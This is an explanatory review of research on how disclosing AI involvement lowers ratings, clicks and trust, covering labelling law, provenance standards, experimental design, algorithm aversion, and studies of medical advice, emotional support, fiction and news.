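# Market penalties for disclosing AI involvement and the incentive to conceal it

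## What is disclosed, and how a disclosure penalty is measured

An AI disclosure is any statement, label or record that tells an audience that AI made or helped make something, or that they are dealing with an AI. People often rate the same work lower, or pay less for it, once they know AI was involved. The disclosure penalty is the fall in price, sales, clicks, trust or rating that the disclosure causes when the work or service is otherwise the same.

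Suppose a furniture maker uses an image generator to make an advertisement for a new armchair, and the picture she chooses looks just like the real chair. She has to decide whether to disclose that AI made the image. Some buyers would like to know. But the trade news site PPC Land reports on a field test in which AI labels cut click-through (the share of viewers who click) by 31.5 percent, and probably nobody will notice if she leaves the label off.

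The law may require her to disclose, depending on where she sells and what the picture shows. Since 9 June 2026, New York has required a conspicuous disclosure in any advertisement with a "synthetic performer". *Understanding New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law*, by the law firm Honigman, gives the penalties as $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law could apply to her if the picture shows an AI-generated person sitting in the chair, but not if it shows only the chair. The IAB, the advertising industry's trade body, has a voluntary framework with a looser test, which PPC Land summarises as whether the AI involvement creates a material risk of misleading consumers. Under that test, an accurate picture of a real chair arguably needs no label.

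### Four kinds of disclosure

The line she is thinking of adding to the advertisement is a maker's own statement. She controls whether it appears, its wording and its type size, and anyone who reads the advertisement sees it. *When Should You Disclose AI Use?*, a September 2026 review of the research by the user-experience consultancy Nielsen Norman Group, calls this proactive disclosure. It gives the example of a television station's article that ends with a note saying that AI helped reformat it and staff edited the result.

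A platform can label the work it carries. Meta already labelled advertisements that its own generative tools had created or significantly edited. According to a June 2026 update to *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products* (Pavón, 2025), Meta was starting to detect the use of other companies' tools and to apply its "AI info" label to those advertisements too. The furniture maker has no say in this. Few of her customers will see the label, because it is on a screen behind the three-dot menu, although Meta notes that it sometimes also appears beside the word "Sponsored". Google's *AI Transparency in ads* explains that advertisers can label their own work or ask Google to do it, and that Google automatically labels some output of its own tools. Viewers again have to open a menu to see the label. Experiments that show a label in plain view are therefore weak evidence of the penalty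 for a label two taps away.

A provenance record is machine-readable information attached to a file about how it was made and with what tools. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which describes adoption as opt-in. A tool that follows the standard writes a list of statements about the file's origin and edits, with a field that marks any step an AI system performed. It adds a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the content that no longer matches if the content changes, and signs the record with a private key. Software that opens the file can check the signature and the hash, but not whether the content is accurate.

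The toolmaker decides whether to write the metadata record, and anyone who handles the file afterwards can strip it out. IPTC (2026), the standards body for the news media, calls the metadata "removable by design" and adds that most viewers never see it unless they install a browser plugin or use one of the few sites that display it. Platforms do read the record, and TikTok uses it to label uploads as AI-generated. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all embed such records in what their generators produce, so the furniture maker's picture may well have carried a disclosure before she considered whether to make one.

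The remaining kind of disclosure is self-identification, in which an AI agent tells the person it deals with that it is an AI. The developer and the business running the agent together control this disclosure, and only the person in the conversation receives it. Because it is about who the person is dealing with rather than a finished piece of work, the person can react by hanging up before there is any service to judge.

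European law now divides these duties between the providers of AI systems and the deployers who use them. Since 2 August 2026, providers must design their systems to tell people they are interacting with an AI, and must put machine-readable marks on generated content (European Commission, 2026, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*). Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed. Companies that only pass on other people's AI content are not deployers, according to the law firm William Fry, and the guidelines only encourage them to keep the marks intact.

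Where no rule applies, the person who decides whether to disclose is usually the one who stands to lose by it. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave 727 people hypothetical writing situations and found that those taking the reader's perspective thought disclosure more necessary than those taking the writer's. When the writer had let the AI take the lead, readers saw more need for disclosure, while writers saw less. Concealment means using AI without saying so where the audience would want to know or a rule requires disclosure. The result suggests that writers are most tempted to conceal AI use where readers most want to be told about it.

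### Separating the label from the work

To measure the penalty, a researcher has to separate the quality of the AI's work from people's reaction to hearing that AI made it. The cleanest design has four cells. For example, a researcher could take two advertisements for the armchair, one by a photographer and one from an image generator, and show each to some viewers with a line crediting a person and to others with a line crediting AI. The invented figures below are clicks per 10,000 viewers.

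| | Labelled "human" | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Made by a human | 100 | 80 |
| Made by AI | 110 | 90 |

Comparing the cells in either column shows the quality effect, which is that the AI's picture gets 10 more clicks when the label is the same. Comparing the cells in either row shows the label effect, which is that the same picture gets 20 fewer clicks with the AI label. That loss is the disclosure penalty, at least when the comparison is with a human label. The two effects add up to +10 − 20 = −10, the change from the top left cell (100) to the bottom right (90).

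Many comparisons use only those two corners, AI work labeled as AI and human work labeled as human. Here that would give a gap of 10 clicks, half of the actual 20-click penalty. If the AI's picture had been better, drawing 120 clicks under a human label and 100 under its own, the gap would have been zero, wrongly suggesting that viewers do not mind AI. A worse picture would make the penalty look too large. If it drew 85 clicks under a human label and 65 under its own, the gap would be 35, but 15 of those clicks would be due to the picture's quality rather than disclosure.

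The arithmetic does not depend on the label effect being the same in both rows. Writing Y(source, label) for the result in a cell,

Y(AI, AI) − Y(human, human) = [Y(AI, human) − Y(human, human)] + [Y(AI, AI) − Y(AI, human)].

The first bracket is the effect of quality when the work is labeled as human-made. The second is the effect of the label on AI-made work, which is the one that matters to a seller who has already used AI.

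Studies of this form have found that AI authorship and the AI label have opposite effects. *AI can help people feel heard* separated the actual source of a message from its presumed source, and found that AI-written messages made recipients feel more heard while an AI label reduced the benefit. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues (2026) gave 145 medical students 40 practice questions, half written by a lecturer and half by ChatGPT, and put false labels on half of each set. The students rated ChatGPT's questions as more relevant to their exam, whichever label the questions carried. The AI label lowered relevance ratings slightly and wording ratings clearly, with the odds of a higher wording rating 0.57 times what they were under the human label.

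Question difficulty and order may both have affected that result. Students answered 77 percent of ChatGPT's questions correctly, against 48 percent of the lecturer's, so "quality" here may partly mean ease. The block labelled "human" also appears to have come first for everyone, so some of the drop under the AI label could be due to fatigue by the thirtieth question.

The four-cell design also has a baseline that the furniture maker cannot honestly use, a claim that a photographer took the picture. Her alternative to the AI line is no line at all. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) included that option. Readers saw one of two very short stories, both written by an AI, and credited to a human author, an AI or nobody. On a seven-point scale, the average ratings were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. The AI label therefore appeared to lower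 ratings by 0.20 points compared with the human label but raise them by 0.15 compared with no label, though neither difference was statistically reliable.

Unlabelled items are also an imperfect baseline, because a label can draw attention whatever its content. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded the brain activity of 30 people looking at real and AI-generated faces with an AI label, a human label or no label. An early signal associated with detecting a mismatch was larger when a face had a label, whether true or false, while the actual source of the face made no clear difference. If other items in a feed carry AI labels, people may also take the unlabelled ones for more genuine than they otherwise would, which is called the implied authenticity effect. Some researchers therefore use several baselines.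 In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, a false AI label on human-written headlines lowered ratings by 0.12 points compared with unlabelled headlines in the same group, and by 0.18 and 0.20 points compared with those in two other groups.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human's judgement or work over an algorithm's, even when the algorithm's is at least as good. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake.

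Algorithm appreciation is the opposite pattern, in which people give more weight to advice when told that it comes from an algorithm. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports this pattern among lay people in six experiments. A meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) described by MIT Sloan suggests that the pattern occurs only when people think the AI is more capable than a human and the task does not call for personal treatment.

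Aversion to AI is only one possible cause of a disclosure penalty. A buyer with no opinion on whether machines take good pictures may still read "made with AI" as a sign that the seller was cutting costs.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of the evidence is stated reactions. Researchers show people something and ask how much they like it, trust it or would pay for it. *How to Disclose?* (2026), for example, measured intentions to pledge money to crowdfunding projects on a seven-point scale. Such studies are inexpensive, and they let researchers control the exact wording of a disclosure and investigate why people react as they do. But participants don't spend any money, and a visible AI label can hint at the answer the researcher expects. People's ratings can also differ from their choices, as in the study *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*.

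Real choices under random assignment are stronger evidence. When chance decides who sees the label and enough people take part, the two groups resemble each other in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Any difference in what they do afterwards then comes from the label or from luck, and the effect of luck shrinks as the groups grow. Nielsen Norman Group describes an experiment by Zoe Purcell and colleagues in which people received messages from strangers and then decided how much real money to send them. An AI-assistance label reduced neither the sums nor the ratings of trustworthiness. This result covers only one kind of exchange and may not apply to others, such as buying an armchair.

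Excluding participants after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. Todasco and Cesare recruited 300 people and dropped 46, nearly all because they could not recall who had supposedly written the story. These recall failures were more common in one condition (27 percent, against 12 percent elsewhere), so the remaining 254 were no longer quite a random split. The exclusions also removed people who ignore labels, and a real audience includes many of them.

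Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert results into a standardised effect size, usually Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. In the short-story experiment, the average was 0.20 points lower under the AI label than under the human label, and the standard deviation was about 1.42, so d is −0.20 ÷ 1.42, or about −0.14. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With groups of about 80 people, the margin of error runs from roughly −0.45 to +0.17, so the result is consistent with a fairly substantial penalty or with none.

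Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found an average d of −0.21 for consumers' responses to AI. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 58 percent of the comparison group would rate above the AI group's average, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. A small d can still be expensive for a seller with thin margins, but estimating lost sales from it requires knowing how ratings turn into purchases.

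Market data record what buyers did with real money, often in very large samples. But without random assignment, sellers choose whether to disclose, and those who do may differ from the rest in honesty, budget or product quality. Cause and effect can also be reversed. People tend to credit pictures they like to human artists, and *Beauty Is Human* (2026) points out that the direction of cause in such a link is unclear unless an experiment manipulates one of the two variables.

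A common partial remedy is difference-in-differences. Suppose a platform adds prominent AI labels to furniture advertisements in May but not to clothing advertisements. Clicks per 10,000 views then fall from 100 to 82 on AI-made furniture advertisements and from 90 to 84 on AI-made clothing advertisements. The estimated effect of the label is −18 − (−6) = −12 clicks per 10,000 views. This method removes fixed differences between the two groups and any change that affected both equally. It is valid only if, without the labels, furniture clicks would have changed by the same amount as clothing clicks. A furniture sale that ended in April would violate that condition.

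Economic models work out what sellers and buyers would do under given assumptions, without adding new observations. They help with questions that experiments can't easily answer, such as whether voluntary labelling would survive if everyone acted on their incentives. In the simplest case, a seller loses D by disclosing. If she conceals, there is a probability p that someone else reveals the AI use or that it is detected, in which case she loses L. She does better by concealing whenever p × L is less than D. If D is 20 and L is 100, she does better by concealing when the chance of exposure is below one in five. Experiments can estimate D and sometimes L, but p is harder to estimate because nobody can count the concealed cases that never come out.

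## Laboratory experiments on advice from people and from algorithms

Researchers were measuring how people react to machine advice long before the debate over AI labels, and their experiments are the oldest evidence on what a seller loses by disclosing AI involvement. The results seem contradictory. In some experiments people avoid an algorithm that plainly outperforms them, but in others they find the same advice more persuasive when it is labeled as coming from an algorithm.

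### After an algorithm errs

For their 2015 paper on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 361 people to act as business-school admissions officers and predict from each application how well the student had gone on to do, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model built on data from past students also made a prediction for each applicant. Some participants first practiced on 15 applicants and saw how the model did, how they did themselves, or both. The rest had no practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count in a round of ten, which paid a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

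The model made large errors, but smaller ones than the participants did. Among people who saw both sets of practice forecasts, the model missed by 23 percentiles on average and the participants by 27. In the paid round, the model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 and the participants' own $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. On a five-point scale, people who had seen only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.49, against 3.04 for those who had seen no results. Seeing their own larger errors did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves.

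The paper reports five such studies, and 83 percent of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people usually chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison, the difference could have been chance. Disappointment that the model was not perfect does not fully explain this. In a larger study about airline traffic, among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 55 percent of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63 percent of those who had not.

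Every participant knew which forecasts came from the model, so these studies measure aversion to algorithms rather than a disclosure penalty. But they suggest that the penalty will be larger when the audience has already seen AI make mistakes.

### The weight-of-advice measure

Logg and colleagues found the opposite pattern with a design much closer to a labelling experiment. They showed 202 people a photograph of a man and asked them to guess his weight. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and could revise their guess. Some read that the figure was the average guess of earlier participants, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took the average of those guesses.

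The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 183 pounds, reads the advice of 163 and settles on 174, she has moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, so her weight of advice is (174 − 183) / (163 − 183) = −9 / −20 = 0.45. If she had stopped at 177, it would be 0.30. A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means that she adopted it fully. The formula is undefined when the first guess equals the advice. Values fall below 0 when someone moves away from the advice and above 1 when someone overshoots it, and Logg and colleagues reset these to 0 and 1 respectively.

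The average in the experiment was 0.45 when the advice carried the algorithm label and 0.30 when it came from people. At those averages, the woman who started at 183 would end 10 pounds from the truth with the algorithm label and 13 pounds from it with advice from people. The standardised effect was 0.42 in favour of the algorithm, twice the size of the average negative response to AI in the meta-analysis by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela.

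The result also held in tasks other than guessing weights. People forecasting the chart positions of songs gave the advice a weight of 0.37 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.21 when it was labelled as human. When they predicted how attractive and funny one stranger would find another, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through a mailing list for decision researchers, to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment. On average, the academics expected people to prefer the human advice.

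Two features of the design limit how far the results apply to sellers in 2026. The human advisers were anonymous members of the public, whom few people have reason to trust on song charts. The other advice was labeled only "algorithm", which most participants took to mean a calculation or a step-by-step procedure, whereas "AI" may now make people think of a chatbot.

### Errors, rivals and control

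The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues gave participants no information about the algorithm's past accuracy. In the 2015 studies, participants without this information either preferred the model or were indifferent. Aversion appeared after participants saw the model make mistakes.

People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it would replace. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task from the 2015 paper with 403 new participants, who saw no past results. Of those choosing between the algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88 percent chose the algorithm, compared with 66 percent of those choosing between the algorithm's estimate and their own. The two groups were almost equally confident in the algorithm, but people trusted themselves more than they trusted a stranger. Some apparent distrust of machines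 is therefore overconfidence. An editor who buys an AI-written article may well think she could have written a better one, but a translator's client who speaks no French has no translation of her own to prefer.

Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals with 301 members of the public on a weight estimate, a business forecast and two geopolitical forecasts. The professionals were harder to persuade than the public, giving little weight to any advice, however it was labeled. This made their forecasts less accurate than the public's when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm.

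People also become more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its output. In an experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020), 288 people forecast students' scores on a mathematics test and could choose to use a model they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The model was used by 32 percent when they had to accept its forecasts unaltered, compared with 76 percent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. Those who could adjust the forecasts changed them by less than five percentiles on average. In a later study in the same paper, the size of the permitted adjustment made no difference to how many people used the model.

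This may help to explain why people who use AI themselves are often comfortable with it while their audiences are not. A writer who edits a chatbot's draft has the control that participants in this experiment wanted, but her reader has no such control and can only accept what the label says.

### Subjective and objective tasks

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, explained people's trust in algorithms by how objective a task seems. People trust algorithms with tasks they regard as measurable, such as giving driving directions, and prefer humans for tasks they think call for intuition or taste, such as choosing a partner for them. The paper combines four laboratory studies of more than 1,400 people with two field studies of more than 56,000.

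One of the field studies used Facebook advertisements that offered either dating or financial advice, from either a human or an algorithm. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019), a summary for marketers, gives click rates for dating advice of 2.1 percent for the human and 0.5 percent for the algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8 and 1.6 percent. The dating gap is very large, but Facebook may not have assigned viewers to the advertisements purely at random, because its system chooses people it expects to respond. The test also measured interest in a service nobody had yet tried, so it cannot show how people would have judged the advice itself.

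A laboratory experiment in the same summary found that a few sentences of description could change how much people relied on an algorithm. All participants had the same task, predicting the future value of a stock index with an algorithm's help. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 in the first group and nearly half lower, at 0.22, in the second. When participants had also read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions, the gap narrowed, with scores of 0.40 and 0.36.

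Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes a second advertising test, in which the algorithmic dating service drew more clicks when its ad claimed that objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose whom to date. Sellers who disclose AI use may therefore deter fewer buyers if they explain what the AI was good for than if they use a bare label.

When a task suits a machine, people also rely more on an algorithm's advice as the task gets harder. University of Georgia's *People may trust computers more than advice from humans* describes experiments in which participants counted the people in a photograph and received advice from an algorithm or from other people's guesses. Participants followed the algorithm more when the crowd was larger.

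The division by task has exceptions, however. Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation even when participants predicted whom a stranger would find attractive, which is a highly subjective task. This may be because participants were forecasting someone else's taste for a study, with no effect on their own dating lives.

### Medical advice

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less likely to use healthcare, and would pay less for it, when the provider was an AI rather than a human. They attributed much of this resistance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular about one's own case. Resistance was stronger among people who considered themselves more unusual than others. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was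 somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human doctor's decision.

Three of their studies set off a dispute about how strong the resistance is. Participants rated their preference between two providers on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant indifference. One provider was always human, and the other was either a second human or an AI, with equal or better accuracy. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that participants preferred the AI when it was more accurate. Average ratings ran from 4.64 to 5.25 when the AI was slightly better and from 5.48 to 5.97 when it was much better.

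In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) agreed that enough extra accuracy can win patients over, but claimed that the same advantage produces a weaker preference for an AI than for a human. The data fit a fixed deduction from the AI's ratings quite well, because greater accuracy raised ratings for both kinds of provider by similar amounts and the AI started from a lower point. In terms of the four-cell table for the armchair advertisement, the quality effect can outweigh the label effect without reducing it.

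The reply also reports an exercise in which people chose among providers that differed in type, accuracy and price. Whether the provider was human mattered most, accuracy came a close second and price a distant third. That ranking depends on the options offered, though. Accuracy ranged only from 81 to 87 percent, and a wider range could have put it first.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) tested the effect of the label directly. In its first study, 1,050 people rated medical advice labeled "human", "AI" or "human + AI". The AI label lowered ratings of empathy (d = 0.27) and reliability (d = 0.28) compared with the human label, but not ratings of how easy the advice was to understand. A second study found the same pattern. Both effects are small and close to the average in the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues.

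The combined "human + AI" label did no better than "AI" alone, which suggests that describing work as "AI-assisted" may not soften a disclosure. The earlier paper *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations or Resist Them* (Longoni and Cian, 2020) found instead that a recommender combining AI with a human did as well as a human alone. The results may differ because of who seems to be in charge. When an AI supports a doctor who makes the decision, the patient knows whom to hold responsible, but the "human + AI" label leaves that unclear.

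### Emotional support

Emotional support should be the hardest case for an AI that discloses what it is, because people see AI as unable to feel or care, and feeling and caring are much of what makes support work (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026). Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak tested this in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024). Participants described a difficult situation in their own lives and later received a reply from a person or an AI, sometimes with a false label saying which had written it. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did. According to a Korean course page on the experiment, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, the AI was Microsoft's Bing Chat, and its replies matched the median length of the human ones. Longer answers therefore cannot explain the difference.

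The AI label reduced this benefit. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) reports that the two sources did equally well when every label was accurate. The AI's better replies had offset the label penalty, as in the version of the armchair example where the gap was zero. The tie also depended on the human writers, who had no training, according to a press release from USC, the researchers' university.

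### Experiments with newer language models

Labroots (2024), a science news site, quotes Wakslak as saying that these effects may change. So far the penalty for an AI label appears to have persisted in emotional support, while at least one recent experiment on economic questions found no penalty. There is no sign of a general reversal in the recent work, but a modest decline would be hard to detect because the experiments use different tasks and scales.

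The clearest evidence that the discount has held comes from a later experiment summarised in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026). An AI wrote every reply, and each was randomly labelled as human or AI. People still rated the replies labelled as human more empathetic. They also rated these replies lower the more they suspected that AI had edited them, so suspicion can hurt a writer's ratings even without disclosure.

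In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to judge answers to economic questions and varied what they were told about whether a human or an algorithm had produced them. The participants did not systematically favour the human answers. The Facebook test had already found almost no gap for financial advice in 2019, so this result is not a sign that the discount is fading.

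In an MIT study reported by Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, both experts and lay people tended to rate AI answers to medical questions as more complete and accurate than doctors' answers, but they still wanted a physician involved in their care. Crediting an answer to a doctor assisted by AI did not raise its rating above that of an answer credited to a doctor alone.

A survey experiment among US adults found that people were more willing to choose medical AI when a clinician was present, according to the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI When Clinicians Still* (2026) puts the increase at 18.4 percent and reports that accuracy mattered more than any other feature. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad*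 summarises five studies in which people were less willing to follow an AI that told them they needed no medical care.

The 2026 empathy paper does the most to separate what people think of AI's work from whether they want it. In its first three studies, participants imagined situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. Each time, they chose whether to read a reply from a human or from an AI (in the first study, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o). Every reply was truthfully labeled. Participants rated the AI's replies more than 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale when undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies. The difference was only about 0.2 points when the human replies were a selection of the best, some of them by trained crisis responders.

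These ratings may be too high for both sources, since people rated only the replies they had chosen to read. The choices are easier to interpret. Participants picked the human in 57 to 62 percent of rounds, even though they made 16 or 20 choices in a row and could learn that the AI's replies were better. Disclosing that a reply comes from an AI can therefore stop some people from reading it.

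## Laboratory experiments on labelled writing, news and images

Fiction is a good place to look for a penalty that comes from the AI label alone, because a short story contains no forecast or diagnosis that could be wrong. If the label still lowers a reader's opinion of the story, fear of error is unlikely to be the main reason. Researchers have run their largest set of experiments on fiction.

### Creative writing under an AI label

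*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, meaning that the researchers filed their plans before collecting the data. In most of the experiments, people recruited online read a poem or a short piece of prose written by ChatGPT. The researchers told some readers, chosen at random, that the author was an AI, and others that it was a poet or a participant in an earlier study. Readers then rated the text's quality and creativity and how much they enjoyed it, or, in later experiments, its overall appeal. The same texts appeared under both labels, so the comparison stays within one row of the four-cell table for the armchair advertisement.

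Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works, reports in *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* that the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2 percent on average. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary written for publishers, reports a standardised effect of d = 0.24 and a statistically reliable fall in 14 of the 16 experiments. The effect size is close to the average of 0.21 that Zehnle and colleagues found for consumers' responses to AI in general.

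*Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, March 2023) reported the project's first results, which showed no meaningful penalty for short stories and one only for emotional poems written in the first person. Later experiments found the penalty in prose too, and no consistent difference between first and third person, which suggests that readers' objection to AI is not limited to writing that sounds like a personal confession.

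The researchers spent much of the project trying to remove the penalty, or to "break" it, as Raj told Dolan (2026) in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. The penalty was at first smaller for stories about aliens than for stories about people, but this difference did not recur when the researchers repeated the test with new stories. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty larger in one experiment and made no difference in the next two. Asking readers to judge coherence instead of artistry did not reduce the penalty. Neither did having them read an article about AI's emotional or intellectual abilities, although the articles changed what people believed AI could do.

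Crediting a person alongside the AI did little to reduce the penalty either. In one experiment, 1,572 people read stories that had won prizes in a writing competition between 2018 and 2022. Compared with a human label, an AI label lowered the stories' appeal by 0.393 points, and a label crediting a person who had used an AI model lowered it by 0.390. Weak ChatGPT prose does not explain these results, since the stories were good and almost certainly written without ChatGPT.

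The wording of a disclosure may still matter. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), people wrote argumentative essays and stories with different kinds of AI help, and other people rated them. Disclosure lowered the ratings most when the AI had generated content, and it often made readers disagree more about the same piece. Raj and colleagues' label for joint work didn't specify how much the AI had done, and readers may have overestimated it. A writer who used AI only to check her grammar might face a smaller penalty if she said exactly that.

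Nearly all of this evidence consists of ratings. In one of the 16 experiments, 864 readers could also give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece, and the AI label made no reliable difference to how many did. This is weak evidence that labels don't affect readers' behaviour, because the bonus was tiny and a plain AI label did not reliably lower appeal in that experiment either.

### Blind comparisons with trained writers

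These experiments do not show whether AI writes well. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) tested that without labels. The researchers recruited 28 writers, almost all from graduate creative-writing programmes, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. Each writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of the passage's content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the books of 30 living authors, one author at a time.

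The judges were the same 28 writers, who never assessed their own work, and 131 members of the public. They saw a human passage and an AI passage with the same content and chose the better-written one. A majority of three experts or five lay judges decided each pair.

| Share of pairs in which judges preferred the human passage | AI given the brief only | AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
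| Expert judges | 82.7% | 37.8% |
| Lay judges | 44.0% | 31.1% |

Experts strongly preferred human writing to the AI output until the models were fine-tuned, after which they clearly preferred the AI output. The experts agreed fairly well with each other, but the lay judges barely agreed, so the lay percentages are a weaker guide to any individual reader's taste. The passages were too short to test plot. The models date from 2024, so the experts' strong preference for human writing in the first column may not hold against current models.

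The two projects suggest that the quality of AI writing and the penalty for labelling it can change independently. Expert opinion of the writing reversed after one change in training, but the label penalty stayed about the same from March 2023 to June 2024, while the models improved, and it applied even to prize-winning human stories. Better models therefore give publishers more reason to use AI but no less reason to hide it. It is unknown whether the fine-tuned model's writing would keep its lead if it were labelled as AI, because neither project tested this and a choice between two passages cannot be converted directly into points on a rating scale.

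A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers, showing them passages they had preferred to another writer's and revealing that AI had written them. One was "pretty horrified". Another realised they had been looking "primarily for just readability" and worried about having chosen the easier passage over the more original one. Many began to value writing for the process and intention behind it instead of for the finished text. Nobody rated the passages again, so the size of any penalty is unknown, but disclosure seems to have changed the standard these readers applied as well as their opinion of particular sentences.

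### News articles and policy arguments

News articles make factual claims, and an AI label makes readers doubt their accuracy. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used an unusually good sample of 3,861 British adults, drawn at random from a list of postal addresses through a survey panel. In mid-2024 each read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

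The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and interest in learning more about the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Both effects are statistically reliable but small. Support for basic income and general worry about online misinformation did not measurably change.

Familiarity with AI seemed to reduce the penalty. Before the article, half the participants read a short text explaining what generative AI is and that news organisations had begun to use it. Wang and colleagues expected this text to make the label more damaging, but it made the label less damaging. Their figures imply a loss of roughly 0.24 points among people who had not read the text and 0.08 among those who had. Wang and colleagues suggest that the text made AI seem more normal. The result needs replicating because it was one of many interactions they tested and it contradicted their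 prediction. If it replicates, the penalty for news should shrink as AI becomes familiar.

People may also infer more from a label than it states. In the headline experiments described earlier, part of the loss occurred because readers assumed "AI-generated" meant that a machine had done all the work.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, measured persuasion directly by asking 1,601 Americans for their views on a policy before and after showing them an argument that GPT-4o had written about it. The argument moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and by about the same amount whether the researchers credited it to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert or to nobody. Of the participants who saw a label, 92 percent believed it, so they had not simply ignored the labels. The labels also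 had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the argument was or on whether they intended to share it.

The results on accuracy may differ from the British study's because the labels were worded differently. "An expert AI model" sounds more authoritative than "ChatGPT", which may have offset some of the loss of trust from mentioning AI. The American study also had only about 530 people per label, compared with roughly 1,900 to 2,000 on each side of the British comparison, so it was more likely to miss a small effect.

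### Why a lower rating need not mean less persuasion

An article is only one influence on a reader's support for basic income, so a fall in the article's perceived accuracy can reduce support by much less. If each point of perceived accuracy raised support by a third of a point, the fall of 0.163 that Wang and colleagues measured would lower support by about 0.05 points. Their estimate for support was −0.022, and the reported p-value implies a margin of error from about −0.11 to +0.06. Even with 3,861 people, the experiment could not distinguish a loss of 0.05 from no loss.

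Readers can also weigh the reasons given in an argument without trusting the writer. For example, they can judge for themselves whether college athletes deserve a salary because they earn money for their universities. They have more need to trust the source when a text reports something they can't judge themselves, such as the result of a trial or what a minister said in private. If so, a label should harm reporters more than columnists, though none of these experiments compared the two.

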